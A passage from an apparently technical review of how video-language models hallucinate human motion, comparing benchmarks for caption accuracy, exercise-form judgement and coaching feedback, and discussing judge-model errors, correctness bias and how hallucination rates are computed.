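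| Model | BERTScore | Errors per caption, counted by GPT-4.1 | Mo-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-Recap | 93.6 | 1.87 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.7 | 2.32 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8 | 2.37 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.2 | 2.41 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.7 | 2.44 | 0.563 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 85.9 | 2.45 | 0.562 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 86.6 | 2.48 | 0.573 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 92.8 | 2.55 | 0.541 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 93.7 | 2.71 | 0.579 |

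BERTScore accepts synonyms but still has the same fault as word-overlap scores, since LLaVA-OneVision ties for the highest BERTScore despite making the most errors per caption. MoPE and GPT-4.1 rank the same four models highest, in the same order. The two rankings differ most on LLaVA-OneVision, which is last by GPT-4.1's count and fifth by Mo-Hall.

This agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on the same reference captions and may share the captions' gaps. If a caption leaves out a movement that did occur, a model that describes it can be marked as having invented it. Lin and colleagues do not compare Mo-Hall with human verdicts. Omissions also lower Mo-Hall, through the recall part of F1, so it does not measure motion hallucination alone. In the worked example, neither method would count the wrong arm or the extra squat as an error, because the three classes do not cover sides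 of the body or numbers of repetitions.

The rule for recognising actions is also crude. It keeps only verb senses numbered 01 in PropBank, a dictionary of verb meanings. The numbers only distinguish one meaning of a verb from another, and running on foot is number 02, so the rule as written would skip it. MoPE's great advantage is that it gives the same score every time, which also makes it convenient as a training reward.

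### Missed details and wrong details

Liu and colleagues start from the facts instead of the description. Their MotionAtlas-Bench, from June 2026, has 2,073 multiple-choice questions about 107 videos of people, animals and objects in motion. The tested model gets a video with one target outlined and describes how the target moves. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answers the questions from the description alone. The options include the right answer, some near misses and "not mentioned".

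In one video, a French bulldog pushes a skateboard along with only one paw on the deck. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly wrote that three paws stayed on the board. GPT-5.2 wrote that the dog rides low and steady, which leaves out how many paws are on the board.

The benchmark's accuracy is the share of facts described correctly, which is called recall in the worked example above. Its recall is the share of facts mentioned at all, rightly or wrongly. The description of the woman would score 40% for accuracy and 60% for recall. Its precision would be 4/6, or 67%, which is higher than the 57% above because the invented sitting matches none of the ten facts, so it isn't counted. A checklist of facts catches an invention only if one of its questions covers it.

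With the target outlined in every frame, GPT-5.2 described 37.6% of the facts correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 36.5%. Each model received only 16 frames per video, and nearly all the videos last more than 30 seconds, so the sampled frames probably missed some details. GPT-5.2 scored 6.3 points higher with 50 frames.

Liu and colleagues built an automatic captioning procedure on Qwen3-VL-235B and report the split between the details it missed and those it got wrong. The procedure describes each event twice from a close-up, checks again where the two descriptions conflict, and merges the result with a description of the whole video. They also tested it with one component removed at a time. The shares below are calculated from their accuracy and recall figures.

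| Procedure | Correct | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.9% | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Without the check of two versions | 36.4% | 27.7% | 35.9% |
| Without the whole-video description | 33.2% | 25.7% | 41.1% |
| Without the close-up | 32.7% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

Even the complete procedure got almost as many details wrong as it missed. The check of two versions raised precision from 56.8% to 58.5%, but the share of facts described wrongly did not fall, although Liu and colleagues credit the check with removing hallucinations. Each component helped mainly by adding more facts to the description.

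A similar checklist would benefit more from extra videos than from extra questions per video. Ranking the models on a random quarter of the questions gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. Using all the questions from a random quarter of the videos gave 0.87. Errors within one clip tend to occur together, so twenty claims about one clip provide less information than one claim about each of twenty clips.

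### Tying a claim to a place and a time

A claim can be true of one moment in a video and false of another. In an example from *OmniCapBench*, a person stands on a terrace, but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus wrote that the person was pointing a leaf blower at the ground and blowing leaves away. The video is about using a leaf blower, so this may well happen at another point in it, and a check that ignores timing could then pass the claim.

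*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu et al., 2025) attaches such evidence to 10,000 questions about 4,974 videos. Annotators drew boxes around the relevant objects and marked the frames where the relevant part starts and ends. The paper's checking system uses GPT-4o to list the objects, events and causes in a model's answer. Two detectors look for each object, and the system keeps the area where their boxes overlap. Two other models search for the time of each event. DeepSeek R1, a language model, compares these results with the answer, and the system sends corrections back to the tested model.

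With these corrections, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.4%. The gain was 14 points on questions about objects but only about 6 on actions and 5 on attributes of movement such as speed and direction. This fits the evidence the system gathers, since a box and a time identify the right person at the right moment but don't show which way an arm moved. Checking claims about limbs also requires the positions of the joints.

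Despite its size, the test provides limited evidence about free descriptions. In its captioning part, the model picks one of four short summaries that differ in one element, such as whether a person drives a car or cleans it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an indirect test of free writing. Another weakness is that the system averages the times reported by two detectors. If one detector finds an object at 2 seconds and the other at 10, the system records 6 seconds, when neither found it.

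### Errors of the judge

Most of these methods use a model as judge at some stage, and its errors depend on what it is given. A judge that gets only the description may fill gaps from its own expectations. Liu and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-VL-235B followed the text less closely than two Gemini models, so they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that gets the video may share the prior of the model being tested. If both models treat every dive as ending in the water, the judge will accept a described water entry even when the clip stops before it.

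The scope of the judge's task also affects how closely judges agree. *OmniCapBench* had Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same model outputs. When they marked whole captions, their average scores were 71.2, 83.1 and 93.9, respectively. In its own method, the tested model writes separate entries for people, objects, shots and sounds, each with an identity or a time. Fixed rules check the structure, and the judge mostly compares short matched entries. With this method, the three scores were 56.8, 58.2 and 57.6.

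Stable scores can still be wrong if all the judges make the same mistakes, so *OmniCapBench* also includes a human audit. On 200 videos, older scores rated a stronger and a weaker model about equal, while people favoured the stronger one by 74.2% to 25.8%. The new scores also clearly favoured the stronger model. But the audit included only videos on which the older scores were about equal, so those scores could not have matched people's preference. The method also requires structured output, which is a different task from writing a free description.

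Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a model judge's preferences can differ from people's. They wrote new captions for three existing collections using GPT-4.1 and joint-angle measurements, then asked a GPT judge and people which version was better. On two collections, the judge preferred the new captions 71.6% and 69.8% of the time, while people preferred them only 57.9% and 55.7% of the time. On the third, the rates were close, at 47.7% for the judge and 49.2% for people. The judge may have favoured a familiar style or more detail.

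Wang and colleagues use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and remove much of what could mislead it. They render the recorded movement as an animated body, with the left limbs green and the right limbs red, and show it to the model with the description and a reference caption. The animation has no pool or bench to suggest an action, and the colours make left and right explicit. To use this method on ordinary footage, a tester would first have to reconstruct the body from the video, and any errors in the reconstruction would appear in the animation the judge sees. Checking claims about objects would still require the original clip.

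Five volunteers compared descriptions from the same models, and their ranking of the models matched the judge's exactly on all three criteria for descriptions. This supports the procedure as a whole, but isolating the effect of the rendering would require the same judge to mark the descriptions with and without it. The matching rankings also do not show that the volunteers and the judge would agree on single claims, because a judge can accept many false claims from every model and still rank the models correctly.

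A tester should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts claim by claim. Raw agreement can flatter the judge. If 80% of the claims are true, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. Correcting for chance agreement also matters for human annotators. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether facts were valid, but kappa was only 0.62, which implies that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance.

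The sample should include claims that are false but expected. For example, the tester can give the judge the claim "The diver enters the water" once with the complete dive and once with the clip cut before the entry. If the judge accepts the claim both times, the tester cannot use it to measure a rate of invented endings like the one in Chen and colleagues' test.

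## Testing judgements of how well a movement was done

Descriptions of a good squat hardly vary: the feet stay flat, the hips sink below the knees and the back stays straight. A model trained on enough of them is biased towards describing a correct squat before it processes the clip. A coach or physiotherapist needs a description of the squat in the clip, which may differ from a correct one by only a few degrees at the knee. Faulty and correct repetitions share the same exercise, room and most of the poses. A faulty repetition is therefore an unstaged conflict clip, in which the movement differs from the description the model is biased towards. Testers can pair it with a correct repetition of the same exercise.

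The test would mean little if models hadn't learned what correct form is. *FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately, with pairs of questions about 30 bodyweight exercises. The first question in each pair is about what is visible, such as where the knees point, and is worded neutrally. The second is about whether the person did that part of the exercise correctly. When GPT-5.5 got the true answer to the first question but no video, it recognised 92.6% of the errors, and 99.2% of the errors it reported were real. It has therefore learned the rules well, but when it got only the clip, it recognised just 48.3% of the errors.

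### Five collections, from squats to dives

In April 2026, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues ran a broader test using five existing collections (*Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*). They work at Sword Health, a physiotherapy company, and at research institutes in Lisbon.

| Collection | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-FMS | 1,812 still frames from seven screening exercises | Answer questions about posture, such as how high the hip is relative to the knee |
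| EgoExo-Fitness | 913 videos of 12 exercises | Decide whether the person follows one instruction, such as "Keep your back straight" |
| Fitness-AQA | 563 videos of squats and overhead presses | Decide whether each of two named errors occurs |
| FineFS | 500 jumps, spins and sequences from figure skating | Give a score from −5 to 5 |
| MTL-AQA | 353 competition dives | Give a score from 0 to 10 |

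The five model configurations were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL-235B in an ordinary and a reasoning version, and InternVL3.5-241B with and without reasoning. The measure for the first three collections is balanced accuracy, which is the share of examples recognised correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. A model that calls every squat correct therefore gets 50% on a yes-or-no task. The measure for the scores is rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the performances in the same order as the judges and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

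| Model | Still frames | One instruction | Squats and presses | Skating | Diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 43.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 51.7% | 56.0% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL | 47.3% | 57.3% | 55.6% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, reasoning | 46.1% | 56.5% | 52.2% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 44.9% | 54.3% | 53.0% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3.5, reasoning | 47.0% | 54.6% | 51.3% | 0.28 | 0.20 |

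No model scored above 57.3% on exercise videos, and Gemini was clearly above chance only on the still frames. That does not prove that movement itself is the obstacle, because in the still-frame task someone had already picked the frame that matters, and each question concerns a single relation between body parts. In a video, the model has to find the lowest point of the squat before judging it.

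The scores for dives are hardly better, since a correlation of 0.06 across 353 dives is within the range that chance produces. Gemini's skating result is uncertain because it is 0.27 in the main results but 0.37 for the same basic prompt in a later comparison of prompts. The published scoring errors are also hard to use. Monte e Freitas and colleagues say their baseline always predicts the average score, and they give its typical error on skating as 93% of the range of scores. The typical error of such a baseline can't be more than half the range.

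Newer models do better, but still not well. *X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined material from many collections, including these five, and put the assessment criteria in the prompt when these were available. On its main test set, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 for judgements such as whether an error occurs, and a rank correlation of 0.47 for scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.21 and 0.45, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.21 and 0.32.

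Systems built only to score these dives reach rank correlations of up to 0.96, so the videos do contain the evidence needed to judge them. Ding and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 40,163 examples of judged movement, and its correlation on the dives rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Some of this gain may come from learning which kinds of dive usually score well. Even before training, the model's correlation was far above every result in the April study, so the two studies probably differ in more than the choice of model, perhaps in the prompt or in the score the model had to predict.

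### Bare skeletons

If a setting such as a gym or swimming pool distracts a model from the body, removing it should improve the model's judgements. Monte e Freitas and colleagues used software to locate 17 points on the body, including the main joints, and drew only these points and the lines between them on a white background.

On the still frames, Gemini scored 59.3% with skeletons and 60.3% with the original pictures, so it did nearly as well from joint positions alone. On the exercise videos, its score on single instructions rose from 51.7% with the original videos to 55.1% with skeletons, while its score on squats and presses fell from 56.0% to 55.2%. The other four configurations scored lower with skeletons on both sets of exercise videos. All these scores are close to chance, so a small change in either direction is weak evidence about what information the models use.

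For skating and diving, the correlations with the judges fell to between −0.04 and 0.08. The researchers suggest that the movements are too complex to follow from a skeleton. But the drawings also leave out things that count towards the score, such as the splash. None of the 17 points is along the spine or on the feet beyond the ankles, so neither a person nor a model could see a rounded back or a lifted heel. A fair version of this test would include only faults that a person can recognise from the same drawings.

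The skeleton test removes the scene, but the prompt for the exercises still names them. If the prompt includes the word "squat", the model's prior about squats can still influence its output, regardless of how the skeleton moves.

### Answering "correct" by default

Monte e Freitas and colleagues tested whether models tend to judge form as good by comparing the share of answers that implied correct execution with the share of performances that were actually correct. Models called far too many performances correct on the still frames and on the squats and presses. Their average scores for skating and diving were also too high. The researchers call this a correctness bias and suggest that models rely on how an exercise should look.

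The bias does not appear in every test. In Zheng and colleagues' test, 58.9% of the cases contain errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 80.6% of these errors, GPT-5.5 recognised 48.3%, and no openly available model recognised more than 37.4%. But Gemini also reported an error in about 62% of the correct performances, compared with about 27% for GPT-5.5. These false alarm rates can be worked out from the published precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Both models have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, so Gemini recognised more errors because it reported errors more often, not because it was better at telling faulty performances from correct ones.

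The usual summary score hides this. F1 gives Gemini the highest result of any model, 72.1%. A program that reported an error every time, without looking at anything, would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 58.9%, and its F1 would be

2 × 0.589 × 1 / (0.589 + 1) = 74.1%

That is higher than any model's score. Zheng and colleagues include a baseline that always answers "correct", which scores 0. A baseline that always answers "incorrect" is harder to beat, so a tester should run both.

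A second bias test changes the wording of the criteria. Monte e Freitas and colleagues gave the models guidelines that describe either good form or common errors. For a deep squat, one version is "The trunk should be parallel to the calf" and the other is "The trunk not being parallel to the calf". The standard is the same, so the answers should be too. (The match is not always exact. The negative guideline for knees in a squat also mentions weight shifting to the front of the feet.)

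On the still frames and the single instructions, positive guidelines led models to answer "correct" more often, and negative guidelines led them to answer "incorrect" more often. The effect was reversed on squats and presses. The researchers suggest that a vivid description of bad form raises a model's threshold for calling something an error.

A simpler explanation is that positive wording pushes a model towards "True" and negative wording towards "False". This would produce both results, because "True" means that the person follows the instruction in the single-instruction task but that the error is present in the squat and press task. A tester can check this by asking whether the person breaks the instruction, so that "True" means a fault. The still-frame task doesn't use these words, but its positive guideline often names the option that counts as correct. The wording made little difference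 in the scoring tasks, which have no such answer words.

The written reasoning of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also contains traces of the prior. One passage reads, "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." Another describes a dive as probably good because it comes from the Olympics. Both infer the posture or the quality from the name of the activity, as a prior-driven description does. But the researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't count how often such reasoning occurs, and written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined the answer. An easy direct test would be to show a model the same shallow squat twice, described once as "a deep squat" and once as "a person exercising", and ask for the angle of the trunk both times.

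### Choosing the better of two performances

The correctness bias could be hiding an ability to detect differences between movements, since a model might detect that one squat is shallower than another and still label both correct. Monte e Freitas and colleagues therefore turned every task into a comparison. An expectation of how a squat should look doesn't help a model choose between two squats, and a guideline applies equally to both, so a model that detects the difference should do well on these comparisons.

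The table gives the share of correct choices, where chance is 50%. For the exercise videos, the balanced accuracy from judging single clips is in brackets.

| Model | Still frames | One instruction | Squats and presses | Skating | Diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.1% | 51.2% (51.7%) | 52.5% (56.0%) | 58.9% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.0% | 54.6% (57.3%) | 50.6% (55.6%) | 56.4% | 60.1% |
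| Qwen3-VL, reasoning | 60.9% | 54.2% (56.5%) | 51.8% (52.2%) | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 62.6% | – | 47.2% (53.0%) | – | 52.4% |
| InternVL3.5, reasoning | 60.0% | – | 49.7% (51.3%) | – | 53.3% |

On video, accuracy stays between 47.2% and 61.8%. The researchers conclude that the biases are real but not the main reason for the poor results.

The figures in brackets allow a stricter check of this argument. Suppose a model judges each clip on its own, then picks the one it called correct and tosses a coin if it gave both the same verdict. Let h be the share of correct performances it calls correct and f the share of faulty ones it calls correct. If the two verdicts are independent, the share of right choices is

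h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + h − f)

which is the balanced accuracy. A strongly biased model wastes most of its chances this way. With h = 0.95 and f = 0.85, it gives both clips the same verdict in about 82% of pairs and gets 55% right overall. A direct comparison lets the model use any finer difference it perceives to break those ties. If bias were hiding good perception, accuracy in the comparison should be well above the figure in brackets.

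The models' accuracy at choosing the better of two performances is lower in all eight cases than their separate judgements would imply. For squats and presses, part of the loss may be due to a vaguer question, since the models were asked which performance had better form without being given a description of the errors. The comparison is cleaner for single instructions, where the instruction stayed the same and the models still lost between half a point and three points. The researchers' conclusion is therefore better supported than their own figures suggest. One diving result goes the other way. Gemini's separate scores for dives, with their correlation of 0.06, would identify the better of two dives only about 52% of the time, but Gemini chose correctly 61.8% of the time, so separate scoring did hide some of its ability.

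Gemini's 80.1% on the still frames also supports the conclusion, since it shows that the model can handle a question about two inputs. But these comparisons were easier, because each involved one relation, such as which hip is lower, and borderline cases were left out.

Other weaknesses of the comparison could make a model look worse than it is. A preference for the clip in one position lowers accuracy, just as a preference for "correct" does. If a model picks the second clip regardless of what it shows in 85% of pairs and is right in 80% of the rest, its accuracy is 54.5%, almost exactly Qwen3-VL's result for single instructions. Running every pair in both orders would reveal this preference. The model also has to process twice as much video. In skating and diving, the researchers set no minimum score gap between paired performances, so many pairs are nearly equal. Accuracy rose considerably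 as the gap grew.

A more basic objection is that the prior can still shape how the model represents each clip, even though the comparison stops it from favouring one of the two answers. If a model infers from the word "squat" that the trunk is parallel, it will infer that for both clips, find no difference and guess. Its accuracy would then be near 50%, as it would be if the model had no information about the trunk. The comparison therefore shows that a habit of answering "correct" is not the whole cause, but expectation could still play a large part.

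Zheng and colleagues narrowed down the cause by telling the models what the video showed. GPT-5.5 did no better when it was given its own answer to the question about what is visible along with the video, recognising 45.7% of errors. With the true answer, it recognised 90.3%, so its main problem is obtaining the observation. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-27B, two openly available models, also improved with the true answer but still missed about a third of the errors. Poor perception can't explain those misses, so these models either don't know the rule or lean towards answering "correct".

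GPT-5.5's accuracy on what is visible was 51.2%, while always choosing the option that describes good form gives 41.1%. To find out where its wrong observations come from, a tester could take only the clips with an error and count which wrong options the model picks. If it mostly picks the description of good form, the wrong observations come from its prior. If its choices are spread over the other errors, it detected that something was wrong but misidentified the error.

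### Swapping the learner and the model performance

Guo, He and colleagues (June 2026) also used two videos in *MotionHalluc*, but asked about the direction of the difference between them. The benchmark has 553 video pairs and 1,540 questions about 32 exercises. The recordings come from a collection that includes motion capture, which the researchers used to line up the two performances and discard pairs that were too similar or too different. An annotator with experience in sports training then wrote short corrections that would make the person in the first video move like the person in the second, and another annotator checked them.

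In one part of the test, the model is asked whether such a correction is right, first with the videos in their original order and then with the order swapped. If the first person squats less deeply than the second, "Bend your knees more" is right, but it becomes wrong after the swap because the first person now has the deeper squat. The 624 questions in this part are split evenly between the two orders, so the correct answer is yes for half of them.

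In another 600 questions, the model must choose the right correction from two options. The wrong one is usually a reversal that GPT-5 wrote, such as straightening the legs instead of bending them. In the remaining 316, the model must choose which of three short clips shows the same phase of the exercise as a given clip.

| Model | Accepts the right correction | Rejects it after the swap | Share of yes answers | Drop in acceptance after the swap | Chooses between two corrections | Matches the phase |
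|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.5% | 38.7% | 76.4% | 30.1 points | 83.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 90.1% | 38.1% | 76.0% | 28.2 points | 81.7% | 68.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.1% | 41.3% | 65.9% | 14.4 points | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2% | 48.4% | 56.4% | 9.6 points | 66.2% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.4% | 1.9% | 98.2% | 0.3 points | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 33.3% |

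Guo and colleagues attribute the failures after the swap to corrections that sound sensible on their own, or to an assumption that the second video always shows the better performance. For LLaVA-OneVision, a bias towards yes explains the results just as well, because it answered yes to nearly everything and swapping the videos changed its acceptance rate by 0.3 percentage points. Gemini also answered yes too often, but the swap lowered its acceptance rate from 91.5% to 61.3%, so its answers depended partly on which video came first.

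A yes-bias and a preference for sensible advice both lead to a yes in either video order, so the tester has to change the correction as well as swap the videos to tell them apart. The table shows how three hypothetical models would answer if the first person in the original order squats less deeply.

| Correction and order | Right answer | Always says yes | Accepts whatever sounds like good advice | Follows the movement |
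|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bend your knees more", original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Bend your knees more", swapped | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Bend your knees less", original | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Bend your knees less", swapped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

To test whether a model assumes that the second video shows the better performance, the tester can put the reference performance first and the learner's second, and state this order in the prompt. A model that still makes the assumption will tend to reject valid corrections.

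The questions with two corrections provide some of this evidence, since a yes-bias can't help a model choose between them. If LLaVA-OneVision had accepted corrections because they sounded sensible, it would probably have preferred the human ones to GPT-5's reversals. It chose correctly 53.5% of the time, which is within the range of guessing for 600 questions. Its scores of 98% and 2% therefore probably reflect little more than a yes-bias, although GPT-5 was told to make the reversals sound plausible too.

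Gemini's 83.5% on these questions is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the difference between the two people or may have chosen the correction a coach is more likely to give. For example, more coaches ask for a deeper squat than for a shallower one. A text-only baseline would show how often a model can answer correctly from the wording alone. A stronger test is to offer two opposite corrections for the same joint, then ask the same question with the videos swapped. The swap reverses the correct answer, so a model that chose from the wording alone would get one of the two versions wrong.

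Some yes answers after the swap may also be answers to a different question. If both people squat too high, "bend your knees more" is good advice for either of them, even if it would make the first person less like the second. The prompt has to make clear that the task is to match the other video. When the prompt included joint measurements from the videos, Gemini and Qwen3.5-plus rejected far more of the wrong corrections.

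### Unsupported advice in coaching feedback

Coaching feedback, like any free description, can avoid errors by being vague. "Keep your balance", for example, suits nearly every performance. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, point out that "The shooter is shooting the ball poorly" can match an expert's comment in meaning while containing nothing the player can use. They propose having a language model rate how specific a comment is and how easily the player could act on it. These ratings penalise vagueness but don't measure whether a comment is true of the clip, so "Your left elbow drops just before release" would count as specific even if the elbow didn't drop.

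*BoT-Feedback* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a score for hallucination. The benchmark, from October 2026, pairs learners with experts in football, basketball and climbing. Gemini 3.0 compares a model's advice with an expert's comment and scores the advice from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: usefulness, agreement with the expert, absence of hallucination and density of technical content. Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.25 across the four, and the weakest model averaged 1.69.

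These averages don't show how much of the advice was unsupported, because they combine the hallucination mark with the other three. The hallucination mark is also narrower than that, since a 1 means the advice is physically impossible. Advice to bend the knees more can therefore get a 5 even if the player's knees were already well bent.

A small study with 15 people suggests that judging feedback by absence of hallucination favours vague advice, such as "maintain consistent footwork and balance", which contains little that could be false. Participants watched the videos and chose the best of three pieces of feedback: one from an unaided model, one from a model that reasoned in set stages, and one from a model that also had body measurements. They chose the unaided model's feedback 10.7% of the time for usefulness and 1.3% for technical content, but 29.3% for absence of hallucination. On that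 last criterion, they chose it more often than the feedback from the model that reasoned in stages without measurements, which they chose 21.3% of the time.

*StreamCoach* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) tests the newest models. The researchers turned expert commentary on football, basketball and climbing into timed comments that praise a strength or point out a fault. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon received each whole video, then wrote their own timed comments.

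| Model | Expert praise matched | Expert criticism matched | Agreement with the expert, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.8% | 24.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | 35.5% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.0% | 45.6% | 0.38 |

All three models matched more criticism than praise, and Gemini 4 Argon matched hardly any praise. A correctness bias would produce the opposite pattern. A request for coaching may lead a model to expect faults, just as a question about whether a squat is correct may lead it to expect a good one. If so, the same model could praise or criticise the same performance depending on the task, and a tester should try both kinds of request before describing the model's bias.

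A comment counts as a match if it comes within two seconds of the expert's and has the same tone. The content can differ, so criticism of the wrong foot still counts. A true comment that comes too late counts as a miss. Missing comments get 0 for agreement, which is one reason the averages are so low.

These figures don't measure how often feedback is unsupported, because the judge compares the model's comments with the expert's without access to the clip. The 6.2% of unsupported content that Liang and colleagues report comes from a manual check of their own reference comments, which they produced from the commentary with the help of language models. In one case, the expert described pressure on a climber's right toe, but the extracted claim put it on the left.

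To measure unsupported feedback, researchers need to check each claim, as they would in a free description, but advice often implies a claim without stating it. "Bend your knees more", for example, implies that the knees bent too little. The clips should also include performances that experts consider faultless. If a model tells those performers to bend their knees more about as often as it tells the others, the advice comes from what learners usually get wrong.

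## How often it happens, compared across models and tasks

On Chen and colleagues' cut sports clips, Tarsier2 hallucinated motion in 52.3% of its answers to plain yes-or-no questions but in 5.7% of its descriptions. Much of the spread in published rates comes from choices like this about how to test a model, so averaging them would not be meaningful.

### What the rates divide by

Even when a model invents few of its claims, many of its descriptions can contain an invention. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being invented, a description with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one invention (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. A model that writes long descriptions can therefore have a much higher error rate per description than one that writes short ones, even if their rates per claim are the same.

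Scores are usually lower when a model gets credit only for answering both questions in a pair correctly. VideoHallucer, a 2024 benchmark, pairs a basic question with a misleading one designed to draw a false answer. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) ran it on five openly available systems in *Beneath the Scores*. EVA, which first chooses which parts of a video to inspect, had the highest score on the basic questions (88.3%) and the lowest on the misleading ones (45.8%). It got both right in 39.1% of pairs. The five systems rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of question, a pattern that a tendency to answer yes would produce if it were stronger in some systems than in others.

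Some scores combine results from different kinds of items. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) combines 409 questions and 302 descriptions from EventHallusion, the test of rare events, into one score weighted by the number of each. With this weighting, GPT-4o's original results of 91.9% on questions and 48.0% on descriptions would become about 73%, which is far from either result.

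Testers also choose the clips. A model that answers "sits" whenever it detects a chair would be wrong on every conflict clip from the Charades home videos, but on only 3% of the chair actions in them overall. For someone who uses the model, the errors caused by conflicts amount to

share of clips that conflict with the prior × error rate on those clips

and errors on all the other clips come on top. A physiotherapy clinic, where many repetitions are faulty, will have far more conflicts than a family with home videos.

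For *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), five experts wrote 141 prompts to make video generators produce scenes that break common sense or the laws of physics, such as a watermelon that explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. The experts then looked for details that models got wrong but people could easily see, and wrote questions about them. The best of 20 models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered 51.4% of the 2,433 test questions correctly. Because the experts were looking for failures, this figure doesn't measure how often models misread generated videos in general.

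Benchmarks with similar aims can also rank the same systems differently. Of the five systems Gong and colleagues compared, Video-R1 hallucinated most in its descriptions on ARGUS but had the highest accuracy on ELV-Halluc, and it came fourth on VideoHallucer. EVA answered only 0.6% of ELV-Halluc correctly, yet had the best result on that benchmark's own measure of hallucination. Gong and colleagues point out that such a score leaves it unclear whether the model or the measure has failed.

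A rate based only on wrong answers also leaves out correct guesses. When Gong and colleagues checked the evidence behind right answers from three systems, they found that 42% to 65% could lack support in the video. The videos had a median length of 26 minutes, and the evidence for a question typically lasted 10 seconds. The systems answered 47% to 49% of the questions correctly when given only those seconds, 27% to 35% when given the whole video, and 27% to 31% when given an equally short stretch without the evidence. This suggests that they could have answered much of what they got right with the whole video without the evidence, and that many of their errors came from using the wrong part of the video. That problem should matter less for an eight-second clip of one movement.

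### Attributing errors to the prior

A wrong answer on a conflict clip may come from the prior, from poor perception or from a slip. Sun and colleagues sorted answers about altered still images in PriVE-Bench into correct, expected but wrong, and otherwise wrong, which partly separates these causes. The same sorting works for clips, but the tester then has to compare the number of expected errors with the number that random error would produce.

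Suppose a tester has 120 clips in which a man does something with a chair other than sit on it. Each question has four options, one of which is "sits down". A model gets 60 right, picks "sits down" 42 times and picks the other two wrong options 18 times in total. If its 60 errors fell at random on the three wrong options, "sits down" would get about 20 of them, give or take 4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 42.

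The options that the prior does not favour give an estimate of the size of the effect. With E for the expected errors, O for the other errors and k for the number of options,

errors due to the prior ≈ E − O / (k − 2)

The two unfavoured options accounted for 9 errors each, so about 9 of the 42 errors toward the favoured option would probably have occurred without the prior. That leaves 33 errors due to the prior, or 27.5% of the clips.

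The estimate assumes that, without expectation, the model would choose "sits down" no more often than any other wrong option. But a man leaning on a chair looks more like someone sitting down than like someone carrying the chair away, so visual similarity may explain some of the 33. To check, the tester can film the same movements at a high counter, where nobody would sit, and count how often the model still answers "sits down".

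In PriVE-Bench, GPT-5 gave the expected wrong answer for 51.3% of the altered pictures and some other wrong or unclear answer for only 2.0%. For each of the eight models tested, expected answers made up 88% to 98% of errors. These shares overstate the evidence that expectation caused the errors, because Sun and colleagues pool yes-or-no questions with multiple-choice and open ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every clear error on it counts as expected, whatever the cause.

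Tests also need unaltered pictures, to show whether a model reports oddities that aren't there. On common objects, such as a basketball in its usual or an unusual colour, GPT-5 was right about 85.1% of the altered pictures but only 72.6% of the unaltered ones. It may have been too ready to report something odd, which would raise its score on altered pictures even if it perceived them no better.

### Priors differ between models

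Using one list of tempting answers for every model assumes that they all expect the same thing. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this assumption by asking six models questions without the pictures and comparing their answers. Agreement was below 80%. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B tended to answer pink when asked the colour of a dolphin. A picture of a pink dolphin, meant to conflict with the expected answer, would match what this model already expects, so a correct answer would not show that it had used the picture.

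Errors caused by a model's prior can also be miscounted as other errors. This happens if the list names "sits down" as the tempting answer but the model's prior favors the man moving the chair. In the calculation above, those errors would even lower the estimate of the prior's effect.

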